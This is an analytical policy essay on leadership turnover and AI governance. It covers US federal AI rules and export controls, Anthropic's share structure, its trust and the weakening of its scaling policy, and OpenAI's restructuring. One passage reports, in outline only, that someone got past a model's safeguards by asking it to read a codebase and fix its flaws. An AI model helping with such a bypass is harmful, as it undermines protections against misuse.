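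In Brazil, the new parties replaced both leaders and staff, so the result reflects the combined effect. At the testing centre, the directors changed several times but at least some of the senior technical staff stayed, so the harm there could well be smaller.

The closest American evidence on leaders alone is Lewis's *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), which used the George W. Bush administration's management scores for federal programmes. Programmes scored better when the bureau's head had been in the job longer or had worked in the bureau before. Political appointees tended to have more education and more varied careers than career managers, but neither trait was related to the scores. The study compares different managers, so it cannot prove that longer tenure caused the better results. Burns, Fall and Raman all came from outside the centre, and none had long enough in the job to make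 up for it.

Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2021), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government*, analysed personnel records covering millions of federal employees between 1988 and 2011. They found that senior career officials were more likely to leave after a presidential election, especially at the start of a president's term and in agencies whose outlook differed from the new president's. The study did not measure whether the agencies then performed worse.

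Staff who stay may also do worse work. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Political appointees came and went with the president's party, but the civil service as a whole showed no such cycle. The researchers then compared each procurement officer's contracts under presidents of the officer's own party with those under presidents of the other party. Cost overruns were about 8 percent higher under the other party's presidents. The researchers think lower morale is the likely reason.

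School tests and procurement contracts are very different from AI model evaluations, and all the American data end before the job cuts of 2025. The studies still suggest that counting directors is a poor way to judge the damage at the testing centre. Who is acting director may matter less than whether the senior researchers stay and whether they still believe anyone will use their results.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House in 2026, could make the centre a safer place to build a career. It would write the centre's existing duties into law and raise its authorised funding to $20 million a year. Transformer argues that the added stability might help the centre attract talent. The bill would make the centre harder to abolish or redirect, but it probably wouldn't give the director any more protection from dismissal.

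## Federal AI rules across two administrations

The testing centre can examine a model but cannot stop a company from releasing it. The federal government has imposed binding rules on AI companies mostly through presidential orders and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. Some of these measures take years to make or undo, while others take only a signature.

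| Measure | Legal form | Who could undo it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' commitments, July 2023 | Voluntary promise | Each company | No end date |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Executive order | Any president | Just under 15 months |
| Reporting rule, September 2024 | Proposed rule | BIS, by not finishing it | Never took effect |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Interim final rule | BIS, with a new rule | 22 months on the books, without enforcement |
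| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Executive order | Any president | Six months so far |
| Controls on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Letter to one company | The commerce secretary | 18 days |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Interim final rule | BIS, with a new rule | In force since 19 November 2026 |

### Promises and presidential orders

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test models before release, with outsiders doing some of the testing, to protect unreleased models from theft, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. They said they would keep these promises until regulation covered substantially the same issues. No agency was responsible for enforcing the promises, although the FTC can pursue a company that deceives consumers about its practices.

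Seven executives went to the White House for the announcement of the promises. By January 2025, three of them, from Amazon Web Services, Inflection and Meta, had left their posts or announced that they were leaving. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was among those who remained.

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot create new powers over companies, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. He told the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety test results.

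A later president can cancel an executive order by signing another one, without a vote or advance notice. The Republican Party promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

### How an agency makes a rule

Rules are harder to cancel because an agency normally has to repeal a rule through the same procedure it used to make it. The usual procedure, notice-and-comment rulemaking, has six steps.

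1. The agency identifies a law that gives it the power to act, and drafts a proposal.
2. If the rule is significant, a White House office reviews the draft, generally for up to 90 days.
3. The agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites comments, often for 30 to 60 days.
4. Staff read the comments and revise the text. They must answer the significant objections, because a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored them.
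5. The White House office reviews the final version.
6. The agency publishes the final rule, which usually takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 days later if it is a major rule.

GAO examined 16 rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years to complete on average, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen.

If an agency starts a rule late in a presidential term and has only proposed it when the term ends, the next administration can drop it by doing nothing. New presidents routinely tell agencies on their first day to hold back unfinished rules. If the agency finished the rule in the last months of the term, the next Congress can cancel it under the Congressional Review Act of 1996 with a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature. The agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law.

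In 2025 this second danger applied to rules that agencies had completed since about mid-August 2024, roughly 43 months into Biden's term. To be safe, a rule that took two years therefore had to be started by month 19. An official who took office five months into the term would have had 14 months to start it. A rule that took four years, the average GAO found, would have missed the cutoff even if work had begun on the first day of the term.

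The official who starts a rule may also leave before it is finished. Under the earlier assumptions for agency heads, an official has about a 45 percent chance of still being in office two years later.

### The reporting rule that ran out of time

BIS proposed a permanent version of Biden's reporting requirement on 11 September 2024. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), developers would have reported every quarter on models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, including their plans for the next six months. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second would also have had to report. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days.

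The comment period closed on 11 October, 101 days before Trump took office. BIS did not finish the rule in that time and has not issued a final rule since. The next Congress could have cancelled any rule finished after mid-August 2024, and BIS did not publish its proposal until after that date. To finish by then, even at the pace of the fastest rule in GAO's sample, BIS would have had to start in August 2023, two months before Biden signed the order that called for the rule.

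Revoking that order did not remove all of the rule's legal support. The law firm Steptoe (2024) noted that BIS also relied on the Defense Production Act, so Trump's officials could probably have completed the rule. They chose to abandon it, which the late start made easier.

### The chip rule of January 2025

BIS can avoid most of this delay when it regulates exports. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export rules from the usual comment requirements, so BIS can publish an interim final rule, which takes effect before BIS collects comments.

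It used this method for the AI Diffusion Rule, which it released on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. The rule created a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips, with different terms for different groups of countries. It also restricted exports of some models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Exporters did not have to comply for 120 days, so the Trump administration would decide whether they ever had to.

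On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and said it would issue a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The formal repeal came 18 months later. Until then, the rule was still law on paper, and companies could not be sure which parts applied.

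This uncertainty gave exporters reason to ask whether an older licence requirement still applied. In November 2023, BIS began requiring a licence for sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the buyer was a subsidiary in another country. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into its new worldwide licensing system, which BIS later stopped enforcing.

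BIS answered more than a year later, on 31 May 2026, stating in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the 2023 requirement still applied. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the Commerce Department itself had created the gap in the rules in May 2025 and that nobody knew how many chips had gone through it.

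This episode looks more like a loss of institutional memory than any other federal measure on AI does. Whoever moved the 2023 clause would have known that suspending the new system put the old protection in doubt, and one sentence in the May 2025 announcement would have removed that doubt. But the evidence does not show whether officials forgot the clause, overlooked it in a hurry or were content to leave the question open. They could also have looked up the clause's history in the Federal Register.

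### Controls on Anthropic's models without a rule

By the spring of 2026 the Trump administration had grown more worried about what advanced models could do. The president was due to sign an order on AI security on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. He signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The order created a voluntary 30-day review period for new models and imposed no new mandatory regulations, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

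Ten days later, at 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

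The order was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop chip equipment from reaching particular customers in China, and that a public rule often follows. Before this order, the department had never used one to cut off every foreigner in the world from a product.

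Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which is based on a copy of the letter. Anthropic gave a different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying it understood that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass.

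The department's legal argument was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. All three were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent the letter. The department probably knew of them but wanted a quick result and chose to read its powers more broadly.

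Lutnick soon lifted the controls. On 26 June he let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he withdrew all the restrictions. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, apparently without receiving a letter of its own. The order to Anthropic may have made other AI companies more careful.

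Speed is the best argument for acting this way. If a model really did give foreign spies a dangerous tool, the government could not spend a year collecting comments. But other companies cannot learn the standard from a letter to one company. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026) whether his department had followed the public notice process that the 2018 law sets out for controls on emerging technologies, and whether it would issue a general rule.

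Five Democratic senators were still asking for the standards in August. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) called for a law to replace "opaque, case-by-case restrictions". Anthropic also supported a process set by statute, and said it should allow the government to block unsafe releases. In *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Kahn (2026) argued that the US government already had a licensing regime for advanced AI and did not want to admit it.

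The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### The chip rule of November 2026

The replacement for the Diffusion Rule came in stages. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). A new interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November, deals mainly with Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries' data centres.

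Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, though buyers with US headquarters are exempt.

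BIS may not have written its own rule. It credited the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which had also ordered the rule (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen before. If the bureau's specialists had little part in drafting the rule, the people who must enforce it may not know what its drafters intended.

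Jensen Huang, one of the longest-serving executives in technology, resigned as chief executive of Nvidia the week before, after 33 years. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that he had come under scrutiny over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

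But his departure probably did not cause the rule. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access to Chips* reported that a small group of officials had already been working on it for weeks. The House had also passed a bill on the same subject.

The new rule has the same legal form as the Diffusion Rule, so a future administration could stop enforcing it just as easily. But it has more time to become established, because two years of Trump's term remain. By the end of his term, companies will have spent money on compliance and foreign governments will have adjusted to the rule.

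The November rule also repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This eliminated the only standing export rule written for AI models, so the Commerce Department will probably have to restrict any other model by letter, as it did with two of Anthropic's models five months earlier.

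### Laws that need a legislature to repeal

California and New York have passed laws on the same subject that no president can revoke. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a frontier safety policy, which describes the tests and safeguards they apply to their most capable models. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

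New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar requirements but a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It takes effect in January 2027.

Newsom leaves office that same month because of term limits. His successor would need the legislature to pass a new law to repeal SB 53, whereas Trump revoked Biden's order on his own. An attorney general who opposes SB 53 could still decline to enforce it.

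The federal government poses the greater danger to state AI laws. Congress can override them, and Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft from June that would have temporarily overridden certain ones. The Justice Department has also joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

A federal statute would be harder to remove than anything in the table. Repealing it would require approval from both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. Three proposals for an AI regulator in the Commerce Department were before Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

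| Proposal | Sponsor or status | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for some of their models' actions |

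Even a statute would leave many decisions to officials. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in July 2027, they would begin in January 2029, the month the next president takes office. Any detailed rules the regulator had not finished by then would face the same risks as the reporting rule of 2024. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the new president could probably also replace whoever was writing them. Congress could reduce this risk by putting the most important requirements in the statute itself, though those requirements would be harder to update.

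### Elections, disagreement or lost memory

Elections explain the reversals of 2025 well. Trump repealed Biden's order six months after his party promised to. The Commerce Department said it dropped the Diffusion Rule because the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Biden's officials had reportedly consulted Trump's incoming team about the rule before issuing it, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025), so the new officials did not lack information. An official who had served for ten years would have received the same instructions.

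The reversals of 2026 need another explanation, because the president did not change. Lutnick was commerce secretary both when BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule as too burdensome and when his department imposed a stricter control on Anthropic's models than that rule would have. In the meantime the models had become much more capable and the president's advisers disagreed about what to do, which both explain the reversals better than turnover does.

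The 2023 licence requirement is the one remaining plausible case of lost institutional memory, and nobody has shown that a departure caused that mistake. Short tenures probably did more harm through timing. When an administration needs a year or more to write a rule and starts late, its successor can easily drop the rule.

Much AI policy survived the change of president. BIS has tightened its controls on China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, with some retreats. The November 2026 rule repealed most of the Diffusion Rule but kept two parts of it. Both administrations relied on the same 2018 export law, which Trump signed in his first term. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use the threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's cancelled order.

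The White House also returned to voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord has no legal force. Its signers described it as "morally binding", a phrase CBS News used in its headline, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). As with the first set of commitments three years earlier, the companies could drop their main obligations to the White House without breaking the law.

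## Anthropic's founders, its trust and its scaling policy

In September 2023 Anthropic committed to stop building more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, a more specific promise than any the AI companies have made to the White House. It withdrew most of that commitment in February 2026. The seven people who founded the company in 2021 were there for both decisions, so leadership turnover cannot explain the change.

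Anthropic's founders had no extra votes on either date. They got them in November 2026, when the company went public. An outside trust elects most of its directors.

### Who votes on what

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, explains that directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law leaves that balance largely to the directors, so it matters a great deal who chooses them.

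| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
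| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), shareholders elect the other three directors in a general vote. The Class F share alone carries a majority of that vote, so the founders can fill all three seats. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

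Anthropic's seven founders control the company but together own only roughly a tenth of its shares. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each has about 240 million Class A shares. These shares also vote, so the founders' total voting power is somewhat above 50.1 percent. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. That would leave the seven with about 2 percent of the company, but the Class F share would still give them a majority of the votes. Elon Musk, by comparison, owns 46 percent of SpaceX's shares.

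No single founder has Musk's power, though. The founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, and if there is no majority, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could therefore lose a vote to his co-founders. However, two charities have irrevocably authorized him to vote their shares, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

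The Class F share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. This sunset clause depends on an event instead of a date, and it could take a long time to apply. Suppose the founders leave independently, with the mean tenure of 15 years assumed earlier for company heads. The chance that a given founder is still there after ten years is exp(−10/15), or 51 percent, but the chance that at least three of the seven are still there is 79 percent. After twenty years, the chance that at least three remain is 27 percent. A quarrel could make several founders leave together, which would end their control sooner.

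### The trust and its members

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Anthropic's Class T share, which has no end date. The trust has seats for five trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that it is a "purpose trust", which Delaware law lets trustees manage to achieve an aim rather than for the usual kind of beneficiaries. The trust at first elected one of Anthropic's five directors, and that number was to grow to three over time or as the company raised money. It now elects four of seven, although one of those seats requires an additional approval.

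Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Ben Bernanke, who joined in July 2026, once held a fourteen-year term as a governor of the Federal Reserve.

The trust's membership has changed much faster than the company's leadership. Only one of the five original trustees, the chair Neil Buddy Shah, still serves, and at least nine people have held the five seats in about three years. No founder has left in that time. The gap in tenure between AI companies and their regulators therefore also exists inside Anthropic, between the founders and the people who are supposed to check them.

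Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, resigned as a trustee in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Anthropic presents its trustees as financially disinterested, stressing that they own none of its shares (Anthropic, 2026). But a trustee who might later take an executive job at the company has a financial reason to stay on good terms with management. No evidence has emerged that this incentive affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. A cooling-off period would deal with the problem and have few drawbacks.

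Of the four current trustees, one runs a global health charity, one runs a national security think tank, and the other two come from central banking and astrophysics. The original five included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the government's testing centre. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus by a frequent critic of AI companies, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

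The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). It advises the company's leaders and receives advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter, gives the example of transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. It would presumably do so through the directors it elects.

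Four directors elected by the trust could in principle remove Amodei, because a board normally appoints and dismisses the chief executive. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in 2023, though he returned after five days. SpaceX's charter gives its directors no such power over Musk.

The trust's majority on the board has been fragile, however. Trust-appointed directors first became a majority on 14 April 2026, as the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston noted, but one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. His seat was still empty in early October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Amodei had the power to break ties. The trust therefore lacked a working majority for at least four months because it had not filled its own vacancy.

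### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic has always allowed some way around the trust. Until November 2025, owners of 75 percent of the relevant votes could change its powers, and another route required majorities of the founders and of certain investors, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Fortune (2026) described an academic paper, published as Anthropic prepared to go public, that treated investors' power to terminate the trust by supermajority as a "kill switch".

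Outsiders struggled to judge how easily anyone could use that power. As loops noted, the charter in force in October 2026 allowed the trust's share to be converted into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent. Any means of dismantling the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was secret. loops called on Anthropic to publish the agreement. Later that month, the company filed its trust and founder agreements with the SEC as exhibits to the prospectus.

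Mowshowitz reads the flotation prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. An earlier report, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), described the employees' shares as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders would need the employees' support to get rid of the trust, but not that of public shareholders.

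Employees are in some ways well suited to this role. They know more than investors about how the company builds its models, and many joined because of its stated mission. But the founders are also their employers, and most employees would lose money if a safety decision lowered the share price. Employees who join a competitor lose their Class E shares, so anyone who leaves for a rival in protest at a decision gives up the right to vote on it.

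### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The policy borrowed the idea of biosafety levels, which laboratories use to match precautions to the danger of the organisms they handle. Anthropic placed the models of the time at level 2. Level 3 would apply to a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or that showed early signs of acting autonomously.

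Each level had its own requirements for protecting the model from theft and for preventing misuse. Anthropic would test its models as it trained them, and it committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the tests showed that a model was reaching a level the company was not ready for. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval, after consultation with the trust.

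Anthropic's original scaling policy, published in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In 2024 Anthropic added that it might also lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without comparable protections, since its own models would then add little to the risk.

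| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Introduced safety levels and the commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tied specific safeguards to specific dangerous capabilities |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added and refined capability thresholds |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrowed the range of insiders that level 3 security had to stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors do |

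Anthropic changed its scaling policy in May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under level 3 protections. The company no longer had to show that its security would stop certain employees with access to the systems that handle a model's weights. The change may have sensibly corrected an unrealistic standard, but one would also expect it from a company that sets its own requirements and has a release date to meet.

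Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and put the strictest requirements in the second group. The company now publishes a nonbinding roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

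This condition makes a pause much less likely. Under the 2023 policy, a gap between a model's capabilities and the company's safeguards triggered a pause, and tests could at least partly reveal that gap. Before pausing, the leaders must now also judge that Anthropic is leading the race, and they can reasonably disagree about that whenever a competitor releases a strong model.

### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

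Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped that clear test results would persuade governments and other companies to act, but tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had done less than it expected. It also doubted that any company could meet the security requirements for the most capable models without outside help. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors carried on.

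This argument has some force. If Anthropic paused and its rivals did not, the most capable models would come from companies with weaker safeguards, and Anthropic would have less money for safety research and less influence over regulation. A pause by one company might delay dangerous capabilities by only a few months.

But competition was not new in 2026. Anthropic had rivals when it made the promise, and the exceptions it wrote in 2023 and 2024 show that it had considered what to do if others behaved recklessly. The disappointing progress on testing and regulation was newer. A promise to pause only if others do is worth much less to the public than an unconditional one, because the dangerous case is when nobody else stops.

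Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read an early draft and told Time that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The new reports might reduce this risk by giving outsiders regular evidence, but outsiders cannot make the company act on it.

The broadest criticism came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. In a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited the February decision. The Center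 counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

Anthropic's prospectus supports part of the accusation. Mowshowitz reads it as putting AI that improves AI at the core of the business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. The overall verdict is harder to assess because the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and they probably disagree about what a safe AI company would do.

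Anthropic now wants governments to require safety measures that it no longer promises to take alone. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists safety practice "backstopped by law" among the company's aims. Amodei has called for legislation to slow the most advanced AI development, but according to Mowshowitz, the prospectus makes clear that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. The company would, however, accept outside evaluators on the inside without waiting for other developers to do the same.

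### Whether the same leaders kept the promise

Anthropic's reversal is easier to interpret than a new regulator's because Anthropic weakened its promise without losing any of the relevant institutional memory. A founder was responsible for the policy throughout its first two versions, first Sam McCandlish and then, from October 2024, Kaplan. Kaplan, who defended the change in 2026, had known the policy from the beginning.

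Kydland and Prescott's account of broken promises explains these events better than turnover does. A commitment to pause required little of Anthropic in 2023, when no model was close to triggering it, and it earned the company trust from employees, customers and governments. Keeping the commitment would have become hard only when a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, and by then the company had much more to lose.

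Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45 percent higher than in the previous quarter, according to Mowshowitz. Zinner reports that the company owes about $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026, out of roughly $900 billion in longer-term commitments, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. The company orders this capacity well before it expects to use it, so it would still owe the money during a pause.

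Anthropic's founders resemble the strict official in Rogoff's remedy for inflation, since they left OpenAI partly over safety and have stayed in charge of Anthropic ever since. The remedy failed here because long tenure cannot preserve a promise once the people who made it believe that breaking it serves the same goal, a problem with no close parallel in the inflation example. The founders may care as much about catastrophe as they did in 2023, but they concluded that pausing alone would not prevent one.

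Keeping the same leaders still made Anthropic easier to hold to account. Kaplan could not blame a predecessor, and critics could compare his explanation with what the company had published under those leaders. A new chief executive might have dropped the promise earlier and with less explanation. The criticism did not obviously hurt Anthropic financially. The company completed its public offering of about $81 billion within two days of the Center for AI Safety's statement.

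The law did little to make revising the policy harder. California's SB 53 had taken effect less than two months before the revision, but it lets a company rewrite its safety policy as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

### Would founder control have helped?

Anthropic's leaders wanted extra votes to protect themselves from outside shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The case for this is stronger at an AI company than at most others, because a safety decision can cost investors billions of dollars while mostly benefiting people who own no shares. Investors who could replace the directors would have reason to choose people who avoided such decisions.

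Anthropic had already shown that it would accept such costs. The week it revised its policy, it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and a dispute followed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with taking bold stands at substantial cost but judges its safety culture still inadequate.

The founders made both decisions without the Class F share. The Pentagon dispute shows that they did not need a guaranteed majority to take an expensive stand, at least while the company was private and its investors had known its mission when they invested. Public shareholders may be less patient. But the February revision shows that the founders could weaken a safety commitment without shareholders forcing them to, since no public evidence suggests that investors demanded it.

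The main weakness in the argument for founder control is that such control protects whatever the founders decide, including a decision to abandon a safeguard. Ordinary shareholders are unlikely to stop such a decision, because they usually gain when a company spends less on safety. Some large investors do worry about lawsuits and regulation, but shareholders other than the founders have at most 49.9 percent of the general vote, so they can no longer win a vote that the founders oppose.

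Founder control also does not protect Anthropic from pressure by suppliers and lenders. Google and Amazon cannot vote their Class N shares on general matters, but Rijo reports that Google can tie part of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. About $10 billion of Google's financing was still to come after the flotation. If a long pause caused Anthropic to miss its targets, it could lose money it was counting on. Zinner cautions that these contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to influence the company.

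The trust is better placed than shareholders to prevent another reversal. If changes to the scaling policy still need the board's approval, the four directors the trust elects could block a change by voting together. The trust would need to fill all four seats with people willing to oppose founders who know far more about the technology. The founders could then ask employees to help them overrule the trust.

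## OpenAI's promises to two state attorneys general

As at Anthropic, a body with a public mission chooses OpenAI's directors. At OpenAI that body is a charity, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California can take it to court. In October 2025 both let OpenAI restructure after the company made written commitments on safety and control. Both attorneys general won new four-year terms in November 2026.

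### Why two states had a say

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most tasks) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and the nonprofit kept control. In 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

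A charity has no shareholders to object if its directors sell its assets too cheaply or abandon its purpose, and the people it exists to help usually cannot sue. State attorneys general can act on their behalf. OpenAI registered its nonprofit in Delaware, where the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI's are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets there, wherever they registered.

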